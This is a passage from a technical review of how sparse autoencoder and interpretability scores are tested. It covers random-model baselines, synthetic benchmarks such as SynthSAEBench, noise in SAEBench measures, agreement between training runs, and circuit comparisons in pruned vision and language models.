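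Weight-sparse models need a different random baseline, because drawing every weight from a Gaussian would make the zero weights nonzero. Shuffling the entries within each matrix keeps the number of zeros and the values of the other weights, but destroys the learned pattern of connections.

A null can also be too easy to beat. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks trained to solve physics equations, whose internal values vary smoothly over space and time. Shuffling a concept's values across positions destroys this smoothness, so every concept in its data easily beat that null. The paper instead runs the same full analysis on untrained networks and on networks trained on other equations, and counts a result only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of their scores. Heap's noise control would be too easy in the same way, since a model can beat it just by giving each word a consistent vector.

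One random model isn't enough for a significance test. With n random draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so 20 draws are enough to get below 0.05, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes. But each draw needs its own SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* needed roughly 12 hours per SAE on one graphics processor, and at that rate 20 draws for each of two models would take about 480 hours. This would be feasible for many comparisons, particularly those on small models.

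### What a null result refutes

When a random model scores as well as a trained one, a high score is not evidence of learned structure. The trained model's latents may still be real and important. Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that SAEs capture nothing in trained models beyond what they find in random ones, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* presents its results as a criticism of the evaluations, not a rejection of SAEs. Latents found in random models aren't necessarily mistakes either, since a random transformer can carry information about which word is present.

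A score that can't separate trained models from random ones can still differ between two trained models. That difference is hard to interpret, because it may only reflect a larger share of word detectors in one of them. Token entropy or a test with known concepts could show whether this is the case.

Beating a random baseline shows only that training contributed to the score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this a low bar, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same trained model equally well. Two SAEs with very different latents could both beat every random baseline, so these baselines can't be used to choose between them.

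## Testing the scores on known features and repeated runs

Random baselines can't show whether an SAE found the features a model uses. To test whether scores reflect this, researchers can build activations from features they chose themselves and check whether high-scoring SAEs recover them. They can also repeat an evaluation or a training run with a new random seed and see how much the result changes.

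### Activations with a known answer

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, replace the language model with a program. The program picks 16,384 random directions in a space of 768 dimensions and adds up a few of them to make each activation:

a = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ is its strength, which is usually zero, and b is a fixed offset. About 34 features are active at a time.

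The program also imitates some of the structure of language. A few features are common and most are rare. Some tend to occur together, because the program draws correlated random numbers, one per feature, and switches a feature on if its number passes a threshold. The program also arranges 10,880 of the features in trees, where a child can be active only when its parent is, and never at the same time as a sibling. If "animal" were a parent with the children "dog" and "bird", an activation could contain "animal" and "dog", but not "dog" without "animal", or "dog" and "bird" together.

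The benchmark then trains an SAE with 4,096 latents on the activations, without giving it the true directions. It pairs each latent with a different true feature so that the average cosine similarity is as high as possible, and this average is the *matched cosine*. A second score, the *firing F1*, measures whether each latent is active exactly when its closest feature is. The two scores can differ. For example, suppose a feature is active on 100 activations, and a latent with a cosine of 0.95 to it fires on 90 of those and on 110 others. The latent's direction is nearly right, but its precision is 0.45 and its recall is 0.9, so its F1 is only 0.6.

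No SAE design recovered the features fully. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an F1 of about 0.88, although they reconstructed the activations relatively poorly. Classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974, so the activations did contain the information needed to identify the features.

Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each latent's contribution before choosing the next, had the opposite pattern, with the best reconstruction but poor recovery. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, reconstruction got worse for the other designs but better for Matching Pursuit SAEs, even as their recovery got worse. Judged by this design's reconstruction, a model with more superposition could therefore look easier to decompose. Stronger correlations between features also improved reconstruction while slightly lowering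 F1.

### Low error with the wrong features

The gap between reconstruction and recovery can be much wider. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* trained SAEs with the correct width and L0 on 3,200 synthetic features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. In the more realistic of two versions, the most common features appeared about once in 16 activations and the rarest about once in 300,000. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, which makes the gap less surprising.

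Rarity can't be the whole explanation. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK recovered only 3 out of 3,200 while still explaining about 67% of the variance. TopK limits the number of active latents for each input, whereas BatchTopK limits the average across a batch. The paper suggests that a strict limit on every input allows fewer other solutions.

The test also has unusually high interference between features. The other 19 active features typically add interference of about 0.44 along any one feature's direction, compared with a strength of about 1 for the feature itself. In the 768-dimensional benchmark, the interference is about 0.2. The 7–9% result therefore shows how misleading reconstruction can be, but it is not an estimate of how many features an SAE usually misses.

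Choosing the wrong L0 can produce wrong features even without superposition. *Sparse but Wrong* used 50 features at right angles to each other in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned them exactly. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true directions and held to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. The correct dictionary has a higher error because it can describe only about five of the 11 active features. Mixing features together lowers the error, as with hedging in an SAE that is too narrow. A researcher choosing between the two SAEs from a plot of error against L0 would therefore reject the correct dictionary.

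Setting L0 too low damaged every latent, while setting it too high left many of them correct. SAEs that began training with an L0 of 2 and rose gradually to 11 still had many wrong latents at the end, but those that began at 20 learned the correct features.

Using the same L0 for two models' SAEs may therefore bias the comparison against one of them. Suppose a baseline model has 11 features active per token and a regularizer reduces this to 6. An L0 of 5 is nearly right for the regularized model but far too low for the baseline, so the baseline's latents will be more mixed. An L0 of 11 would instead be too high for the regularized model.

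*Sparse but Wrong* proposes a check based on the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latent directions. Latents that mix features share components, which raises this average. In the synthetic tests, the average was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing performed best near the same L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The curve can be nearly flat over a wide range, so the check is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding the right one. A researcher comparing two models should compare where the curves start to rise rather than their heights, because a regularizer may change how much directions overlap.

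The third result comes from a real language model, the Sparse Transformer of Korznikov and colleagues, in which each feed-forward layer's output is a sum of at most eight known vectors, one for each active neuron. They trained an SAE on one layer's output, with 8,192 latents to match its 8,192 neurons and eight active at a time. The SAE's normalized error was only 0.038, but the average cosine between a neuron's vector and the closest latent was 0.465. Even random directions would score roughly 0.24, since the best of 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions is fairly close to any target.

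Changing the number of active latents or the SAE design gave cosines between 0.365 and 0.469. A transcoder, which predicts the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709, with an error of 0.01. The SAE's decoder could have represented the true vectors exactly, but its simple encoder may not be able to identify the eight active neurons from the output alone.

The Sparse Transformer's neurons are easy to describe, but an SAE trained on their output mostly fails to find them. So when a fresh SAE is used to test a regularizer and shows no improvement, the regularizer may still have worked. It is worth trying a transcoder, or the model's own neurons, before concluding that it failed.

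### Chanin's audit of SAEBench

Researchers often compare SAEs with the tests in SAEBench. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six of them. They include automated interpretability, the causal-editing test, which is called RAVEL, and sparse probing, here with a classifier that uses only the k most informative latents. Two others need defining:

- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) trains a classifier on biased data, for example where profession and gender always go together, then deletes the N latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
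- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) deletes the N latents that matter most to a classifier for one class, such as a profession, and measures how much more this harms that classifier than the classifiers for other classes.

The sixth test is a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five.

Chanin first ran every test five times on the same SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed, so any variation in the scores is noise from the evaluation.

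| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
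| RAVEL, cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The last column shows how far apart two SAEs' scores must be, with one evaluation each, for the gap to be significant at the 95% level. If s is the standard deviation of one score, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of s√2. Because s comes from only five runs, the multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96, which gives a threshold of 3.93s. For TPP with N = 50, one SAE would have to score nearly twice as high as the other to reach the threshold.

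The second test tracked scores during training, on the assumption that a good score should rise as an SAE learns. Chanin trained four quite different SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each. TPP rose during training for all four when N was 10 or less, but fell for all four when N was 50 or more. For one SAE, TPP rose by 0.028 per billion tokens at N = 10 and fell by 0.062 at N = 500. SCR fell for two of the four even at N = 10, the standard setting.

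This part of the audit also compared four very similar Matryoshka SAEs, which differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used. Chanin used three training runs of each version to separate differences between versions from differences between runs and fluctuations during training. The version accounted for more than 20% of the variance in only seven of 34 scores, a share that would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand.

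Four of the seven were basic measures: squared error, explained variance, the cosine between activation and reconstruction, and the share of latents that ever fire. The other three were RAVEL's disentangle score and probing on 113 datasets with one latent and with five. The loss after splicing in the reconstruction and the automated interpretability score both fell short, at about 16%. The other 27 scores are not necessarily insensitive, because the four versions may have been equally good by those measures. But a researcher using those 27 scores on similar SAEs would have been unlikely to find one version that was consistently best.

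The third test checked whether SAEs that recover known features better also score higher. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the synthetic benchmark and also built a perfect one, with the true directions and the true activations. At the standard N = 10, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs had higher SCR scores than the perfect one. One likely reason is that the perfect SAE needs very few latents to represent the unwanted attribute, so deleting ten also removes latents that represent other attributes. Among the trained SAEs, the rank correlation between SCR and matched cosine was 0.65 at N = 10 but −0.64 at N = 500. For TPP, it was −0.03 at N = 10.

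Sparse probing did better, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 depending on the task and the number of latents, but it can still miss large differences between SAEs. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE identified single features with over 99% accuracy, even though the SAEs' matched cosines ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP and considers 113-dataset probing the most reliable of the tests. That seems right for ranking SAEs, but probing misses decoder errors that SCR and TPP can detect. When Chanin shuffled a Gemma SAE's decoder so that every latent had the wrong direction, sparse probing and automated interpretability scores hardly changed, because both tests use only the latents' activations. SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero, and RAVEL's disentangle score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Anyone who drops SCR and TPP still needs a test that uses the decoder,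 and RAVEL is the best candidate among these six.

### Checking a small gain from a regularizer

Suppose a researcher trains one model with a regularizer and one without, fits a fresh SAE to each, and runs each test once. The scores below are invented, but the thresholds use the noise from Chanin's table. The last column shows the lower thresholds that would apply if the researcher averaged five evaluations of each SAE.

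| Score | Baseline | Regularized | Gain | Threshold, one evaluation | Threshold, five evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.770 | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Probing, 5 datasets, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.740 | 0.018 | 0.035 | 0.013 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.850 | 0.011 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.200 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.012 |

All four scores improved, but only the first gain is larger than the noise with one evaluation each, whereas all four would be with five. (The five-evaluation threshold is about 1.5s by the audit's formula, although its text gives 1.0s.) Evaluation noise is therefore easy to reduce. It also varies by up to a factor of about two between SAEs, so a careful researcher would measure it again instead of reusing these figures.

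Training either model again might change the score by as much as the difference between them, so passing the threshold doesn't show that the regularizer caused that difference. Suppose the researcher trains two more pairs of models, and the gains on 113-dataset probing are 0.001 and −0.002. The average over the three pairs is 0.002, with a 95% interval from about −0.009 to 0.013, so the gain that looked most secure could easily be zero. Even if a regularizer had no effect, a researcher who checked 34 scores at the 95% level would expect one or two to pass by chance.

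The same check applies to published results. Whitening raised the average one-latent probing score of TopK SAEs by 0.055, which is more than the 0.035 needed for a single pair. In the study that pruned Gemma-2-9B, the TPP score fell from 0.060 to 0.030. At any N of 10 or more, that drop would be within the noise Chanin measured, so it is weak evidence that pruning did any harm.

### Agreement between training runs

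A more basic repetition is to train the SAE again from a different random start. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired up the latents of two such SAEs, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 30% of latents were shared for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, and 42% for SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the others. Some of these unshared latents had accurate descriptions, so a good description doesn't mean another run would find the same latent.

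*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should routinely report the agreement between two dictionaries, measured by matched cosine. It proposes checking this measure against the recovery of true features in synthetic data.

Agreement between independent runs might also serve as a measure of decomposability. If a model's activations have one clear decomposition, independent runs should find it, and if a regularizer makes the decomposition clearer, agreement should rise. The measure needs no labels or judge. The researcher would measure agreement among SAEs trained on the same model, then compare the levels for the two models, because the directions in separately trained models don't correspond.

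Agreement between repeated runs depends on how the SAE is set up. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell when SAEs had more latents or more active latents, and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs agreed more than TopK SAEs. On GPT-2, adding a small penalty to TopK SAEs made the most important latents far more repeatable with almost no change in error. A regularizer that altered the number of features, or how quickly an SAE learned them, could therefore change agreement without making the decomposition clearer.

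Agreement can also rise because the dictionary shrinks. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) penalized the weights of TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, leaving the language model unchanged. The share of surviving latents common to three runs rose from under 2% to about 35%, but about 90% of the latents died. In one setting, the number of survivors fell from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of shared latents rose only from at most about 330 to about 600. The average interpretability score barely changed, and 115 of the 300 surviving latents sampled had no valid description. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller SAE without the penalty would have learned similar latents.

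However, low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the decomposition failed. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent's decoder direction reappeared in another run. The average was about 75%. This isn't comparable with the 30% for Llama, because the matching rule was looser and the SAE was smaller. Many latents reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

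Deleting the stable latents harmed reconstruction and prediction much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable latents fire less often. The unstable latents mostly responded to details such as word fragments and punctuation.

However, the unstable latents of different runs covered much the same part of the activation space. For example, one SAE might describe a three-dimensional region with latents along the x, y and z axes, while another uses the directions (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. These are also at right angles and cover the same region, but no cosine between the two sets is above 0.67, so no pair would count as a match at a threshold of 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues saw this in synthetic data too, where SAEs recovered the space that a group of true features occupied but not the individual features.

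High agreement between runs also doesn't mean that the latents are correct. *Sparse but Wrong* found in synthetic tests that training with too low an L0 moved SAEs away from the true features even when they started at those features, so several runs could settle on similar mixtures of features. Agreement is better as a supporting measure than as a definition of decomposability. It is more convincing when a researcher reports the number of shared latents and the variance they explain alone, as well as the percentage shared, because removing unshared latents would raise only the percentage.

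### What synthetic data leaves out

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound, because if an SAE fails on data that fits its assumptions perfectly, there is little reason to expect it to succeed on a language model. The benchmark also reproduces several patterns from real models, such as Matryoshka SAEs probing well but reconstructing poorly. Success on the benchmark is weaker evidence than failure, because every synthetic feature is a single straight direction, while some concepts in real models have other shapes, such as circles.

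It is also unclear how to make a test with known features realistic, because nobody knows how many features a real model has, or their correlations and hierarchy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that their features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. The settings chosen can change how accurate a score appears. When Chanin varied how often features fired and how much their strengths varied, the correlation between SCR and matched cosine ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, although each new version had only five trained SAEs.

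Synthetic activations also don't come from text, and no later layers use them, so they can't be used to test automated interpretability, splice cost, circuit size or RAVEL. The Sparse Transformer partly fills this gap because it processes real sentences and has known parts. But it has only five layers and was trained only on simple stories, and its neurons, though known parts of the computation, may not be the features a dense model would represent.

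For studying regularizers, the benchmark's most important omission is model training. Its features are fixed in advance, so it can't show what a penalty does to a network. But it can show how the scores respond to a suspected side effect, such as the loss of rare features. A researcher could delete the rarest quarter of the synthetic features, train new SAEs and see which scores improve. Those scores could also improve when a regularizer makes a real model lose rare features.

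## Controlled comparisons that apply several measures to the same models

Many claims about regularizers rest on one measure applied to one pair of models. A stronger design applies several measures to the same models to check whether the results are consistent for a single change in training. It also adds a control that is identical to the regularized model except for the regularizer. Without this control, the regularizer is seldom the only difference between the models. The regularized model may also have extra training steps, a different learning rate or a wider network, and any of these could change a score by itself.

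### Three older comparisons

Researchers made comparisons like this on image models years before anyone trained SAEs on language models. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues used images in which people had labelled regions with concepts such as "lamp" or "striped". A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the region where it was most active overlapped enough with the region labelled with that concept, and a layer's score was the number of different concepts its units detected. Networks trained from different random starts scored about the same. Training without dropout, which randomly switches off units, gave more texture detectors but fewer object detectors. Batch normalization, which standardizes each unit's activations during training, lowered the score considerably.

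Bau and colleagues also rotated one layer's activations at random, which kept all the information in the layer but sharply reduced the number of detectors. They suggested that batch normalization may have a similar effect by making it easier for training to rotate a layer's axes. A regularizer that improves neuron scores may therefore only have lined features up with neurons. A newly trained SAE can help show whether it did more than that, because rotating the SAE's dictionary along with the activations leaves its reconstruction error unchanged.

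*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) studied regularizers meant to give each entry of a representation its own meaning, such as an object's colour or angle. The researchers trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, using six methods and 50 random seeds per setting. The seed and the strength of the regularizer affected the scores more than the choice of method did, and a bad setting could beat a good one because of the seed alone. Most of the six metrics were correlated, though the strength of the correlation varied by dataset, and one metric largely disagreed with the others. Comparing one regularized model with one baseline could easily have ranked two of these methods in the wrong order.

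Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, trained a measure directly. They scored each neuron by

selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

where a is its average activation on its favourite class and b is its average activation on all other classes. They then added a term to the training loss that pushed selectivity up in some networks and down in others. Pushing it up lowered accuracy. Pushing it down raised accuracy by over two percentage points on one dataset, and on another they could cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 at no cost. They also checked that the networks had not simply moved the selectivity from single neurons to combinations of neurons. A regularizer can thus be very good at improving a score that the network doesn't need to be high. Training the score in both directions is a useful test, and few studies of newer regularizers include it.

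### Pruned vision transformers

*Sparse but Not Simpler*, by Siyu Zhang, is the most thorough comparison of this kind. It tests whether pruning, which sets a trained model's less important weights to zero, makes the model simpler. The main model is DeiT-III, a transformer that sorts images into the ImageNet dataset's 1,000 classes. The main pruning method, Wanda, scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of the activations it receives, then removes the lowest-scoring weights.

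Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights and finetuned the rest for two epochs to recover accuracy, which reached 80.4% and 61.5% respectively, compared with 83.7% for the original model. As a control, Zhang finetuned a copy of the dense model in the same way without pruning it, and its accuracy was 81.6%. Other pruned models recovered accuracy by learning to imitate the dense model's predictions. They need no separate control, because the dense model's predictions already match the target exactly.

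The study measures five things:

- **Weights:** how cleanly each feed-forward block splits into groups of units with weak connections between groups. The *modularity gap* is the difference from copies with shuffled weights.
- **Neurons:** how well the neurons that matter most for a class separate its images from others. This *discriminability* is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.
- **SAE latents:** the same score for the latents of a fresh SAE trained on each model.
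- **Circuits:** how many nodes the model needs to decide whether an image belongs to a class.
- **Attribution maps:** how well a map of the important pixels predicts which deletions will lower the model's confidence, compared with deleting pixels at random.

| Measure | Dense | Dense, finetuned | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity gap (higher is simpler) | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
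| Neuron discriminability (higher is better) | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| SAE latent discriminability (higher is better) | 0.687 | 0.673 | 0.661 | not compared |
| Circuit size, share of all nodes (lower is simpler) | 15.0% | about 15.2% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Attribution gain over random (higher is better) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

Only the weights became simpler than in the dense model, and much of that change comes from where the zeros are. When Zhang compared the 70% model with shuffled copies that kept the zeros in place, the gap was 0.33 instead of 0.54.

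### Comparing circuits at matched fidelity

Zhang found circuits with learned masks over 74,160 nodes, adapting the method that Gao and colleagues used for language models. One of the three changes was to train the masks to reproduce the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels. When the masks were trained on labels, the search could find circuits for rules that the model doesn't follow. In one test, it found a circuit that assigned images of an unrelated class to the target class with 92.9% accuracy.

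The second change limits how much layer normalization can amplify the few remaining nodes. Freezing each normalization at the full model's scale made training unstable, and nine circuits collapsed to zero nodes. Zhang instead used a *clamp*, which divides by the larger of the full model's scale and the circuit's own. The circuit can then shrink its activations but can't amplify them more than the full model would.

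The third change concerns how to make circuit sizes comparable. Gao and colleagues pruned every model to the same task loss. Zhang also matched the circuits' performance, but measured it by how well each circuit reproduces its own model's decisions. This *fidelity* is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of images on which the circuit and the model agree, and c is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a badly damaged model assigns only 10 of 100 images to a class. A circuit that never predicts the class agrees with the model on 90 images, so p is 0.9, but c is also 0.9, so κ is 0.

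For each class, Zhang set the target at the lowest κ among the models' trained circuits, then removed the lowest-ranked nodes from every circuit until its κ only just reached the target. For the American alligator, the dense model's circuit had a κ of 0.72 and the least faithful circuit had 0.68, so trimming reduced the dense circuit from 16.7% of the nodes to 15.8%.

At matched fidelity, the pruned models' circuits were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger than the dense model's. In a separate matched comparison that included the finetuned control, finetuning alone added 0.24 points and pruning to 70% added another 0.58.

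Counting weights gives a very different picture. For every 1,000 weights in the dense model, an average circuit contains 228. Pruning 70% of the weights leaves 300, and the circuit contains 24.2% of them, or about 73. Pruning 90% leaves 100, and the circuit contains about 25. The circuits therefore have roughly 3 and 9 times fewer weights, but only because the whole model has fewer. They use a slightly larger share of the remaining weights. This share is easy to check in any sparse model, and a study that counted only weights would have reported a large simplification.

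A different extraction method could have reversed the result. In a test on 20 classes without the clamp, the circuits of the models pruned to 70% and 90% looked smaller than the dense model's by 0.18 and 2.32 points, though neither difference was statistically clear. Matching circuits by raw agreement also made the 90% model's circuits look smaller. The order of the training images mattered even more, since showing all images of the class first made the 90% model's circuits 6.1 points larger than the dense model's, versus 1.46 points when the images were shuffled.

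The evidence that pruned models' circuits are no smaller than the dense model's is stronger than the evidence that they are larger. Mean ablation damages pruned models more than the dense model. When Zhang replaced a random 10% of nodes with their averages, the dense model kept 76% of its accuracy, the finetuned 70% model kept 50% and the 90% model kept 2%. A pruned model's circuit may therefore need extra nodes under mean ablation just to keep the model working. When Zhang instead replaced nodes with their activations on other images, the 70% model's circuits were still larger than the dense model's, but the 90% model's were about the same size.

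A separate test shows that a class's circuit contains weights that matter particularly to that class. Zhang pruned the dense model to 70% without finetuning, which badly damaged some classes, and then restored only the removed weights inside one class's dense circuit. Summed over 100 classes, this reversed 93% of the damage. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random sets of nodes reversed at most 42%. The test used only circuits from the dense model, so it is weaker evidence about the pruned models' circuits.

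### The effect of finetuning alone

Neuron discriminability was 0.853 in the original model, 0.773 after finetuning alone, and 0.791 in the 70% model, so pruning raised it slightly relative to the finetuned control. Without that control, pruning would appear to have lowered it. Across the neuron, SAE and attribution measures, finetuning had at least as large an effect as pruning to 70% in 10 of 14 comparisons. A gentler finetune, which kept accuracy at 83.0%, still changed four of six measures at least as much as pruning did.

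SAE reconstruction shows the same problem. The FVU was 0.75% for the dense model, 3.86% for the finetuned control and 5.94% for the 70% model. Pruning seems to multiply the error by about eight relative to the dense model, but by only about 1.5 relative to the control. These SAEs were trained on only one token per image, the one used for classification, and most of their latents never fired, so the figures may not hold for other SAEs.

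When Zhang repeated the comparisons on an older model, DeiT-B, finetuning made SAE latents more discriminative instead of less. A researcher therefore can't estimate the effect of finetuning on one model and subtract it from the results for another.

An attribution map's score can improve for reasons unrelated to the map's quality. A common test deletes pixels in the order given by the map and records how quickly the model's confidence falls, so a lower average confidence counts as a better map. This average fell from 0.216 in the dense model to 0.084 in the 90% pruned model. With pixels deleted in random order, it also fell, from 0.394 to 0.093, so the pruned model was losing confidence whatever the order.

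Zhang also checked whether the measures agreed class by class. If pruning simplified how a model recognizes alligators, for example, the alligator circuit should shrink and the other alligator scores should improve. The strongest correlation between a change in circuit size and a change in any other measure was 0.15, which was not distinguishable from zero. Noise probably doesn't explain this, since the circuit and attribution scores were fairly repeatable. At least for this kind of change, a model that improves on one measure shouldn't be expected to improve on the others as a result.

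Zhang's intervals cover variation between classes but not between repeated finetuning runs. This is the main weakness, and it is the same one that the disentanglement study exposed. The effect's consistent direction across pruning and recovery methods helps, but results from several finetuned copies of each model would be better evidence.

### Why sparse language models gave a different answer

OpenAI's weight-sparse language models had circuits 16 times smaller than those of dense models. Pruning had no similar effect on vision transformers, which could have several explanations.

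Part of the contrast probably comes from whether circuit size is measured in nodes or edges. The 16-fold figure counts edges, and Zhang's circuits also shrank a great deal when counted in weights. This can't explain all of the contrast, because Drori mostly found smaller circuits in sparse language models even when counting nodes. But those models were wider than the dense one, while pruning leaves a model's width unchanged, and width may matter a lot. When Gao and colleagues made their models wider with the same number of nonzero weights, the circuits became smaller and the models predicted better.

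**Images or code.** Choosing between two quotation marks is much easier than telling an alligator from 999 other classes. That could explain why an image circuit has about 11,000 nodes and the string-closing circuit has 12, but not why sparsity helped in one case and not in the other. Images also don't rule out smaller circuits, since *Sparse but Not Simpler* cites an earlier study in which training image networks to form clusters gave them smaller class circuits, although the clusters were no more specialized for particular classes.

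**Sparsity during or after training.** Zhang's preferred explanation is that training can organize a computation around sparse connections, while pruning only removes weights from a computation that is already organized. This seems plausible, but the language models began dense and became sparse gradually, so "sparse from the start" doesn't quite describe them. Their pattern of connections could keep changing during training, whereas Zhang fixed the pattern before finetuning.

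Evidence from GPT-2 complicates this explanation. Yan and colleagues split a trained model into sparse factors and got circuits at least as good as those of a sparse-trained model. The factoring and finetuning used 20.6 million tokens, while the sparse training used 2.9 billion. Sparsity during training is therefore not necessary for small circuits. But unlike pruning, factoring creates new units, so the important difference may be whether a method can change the units.

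Moderate sparsity may be too weak to reorganize a model, whenever it is applied. The sparsest language models kept about 0.1% of their weights, while Zhang's models kept 30% or 10%. The sparse-trained GPT-2 kept about 32%, and two of its four circuits failed the necessity test. The vision transformers could not have been made much sparser, since they had already lost over 20 points of accuracy at 90% sparsity.

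The existing studies differ in all four respects, so their results can't separate these explanations. Zhang suggests training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from scratch. It would also help to run the reverse experiment by pruning one of OpenAI's dense code models, finetuning it alongside a dense control, and counting both nodes and edges at matched fidelity.

The language-model result also needs a control for activation sparsity. Besides making the weights sparse, Gao and colleagues limited the number of nonzero activations, and found that a moderate limit improved the trade-off between loss and circuit size. Comparison with a dense-weight model under the same activation limit would show how much of the gain comes from weight sparsity.

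Other measures on sparse language models give mixed results. In agreement with the circuit results, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found individual weights easier to describe in sparse models than in dense ones, especially the weights with the largest effects. About a quarter of those weights had a description that held up on new text.

In contrast, Gao and colleagues found that, with the total number of parameters fixed, having fewer nonzero weights made circuits smaller but generally made their nodes harder to reduce to two values. They tested this by replacing every node's activation with a two-valued step function and measuring how much worse the circuit did. A node that can be reduced this way is easier to explain, because one needs to say only when it is on, not how strongly. The results were noisy, and some nodes that failed the test were still understandable, such as one that tracked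 three levels of bracket nesting. Still, a report of circuit size alone would have been incomplete, because the same regularizer made the other measure worse.

### Pruned language models and their SAEs

Reconstruction error can improve even when pruning destroys a model. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) pruned three language models without finetuning them afterwards, then trained three to five fresh TopK SAEs on each version. Some of their results are below. Perplexity is the exponential of the prediction loss, so a perplexity of 64 is as bad as guessing evenly among 64 tokens.

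| Model | Pruning | Perplexity | FVU of fresh SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | none | 64.2 | 0.367 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 30% | 822 | 0.350 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 60% | 110,751 | 0.241 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | none | 17.7 | 0.356 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Wanda, 50% | 53.1 | 0.376 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Magnitude, 50% | 2,583 | 0.487 |

At 60% pruning, Gemma predicts little better than random guessing over its vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, yet its activations were the easiest to reconstruct. Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning squeezed the activations into fewer dimensions. Comparing each SAE with PCA on the same activations would test this. In Llama, FVU rose instead, so the direction of pruning's effect isn't consistent across models. Borobia and colleagues also didn't finetune the pruned models, so they couldn't compare models that perform equally well.

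The result can depend on the choice of SAE. After magnitude pruning removed half of Gemma 3's weights, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) fell from 0.367 to 0.285 for fresh SAEs but rose from 0.011 to 0.077 for a public SAE trained on the original model. The public SAE tests whether the activations still resemble the original ones, so only the fresh SAEs test whether the new activations are easy to reconstruct. The absolute scores of the two kinds of SAE aren't comparable because their training settings differed.

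Gupte and colleagues used old SAEs throughout, so their study tests whether existing SAEs still work after pruning. It also shows that measures can disagree about the same damage. In the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, magnitude pruning to 50% lowered loss recovered only from 0.988 to 0.953, which alone would suggest that the SAEs were nearly intact. But the score for removing a spurious correlation fell from 0.305 to 0.130, a drop far larger than the noise Chanin measured for this test on a single SAE.

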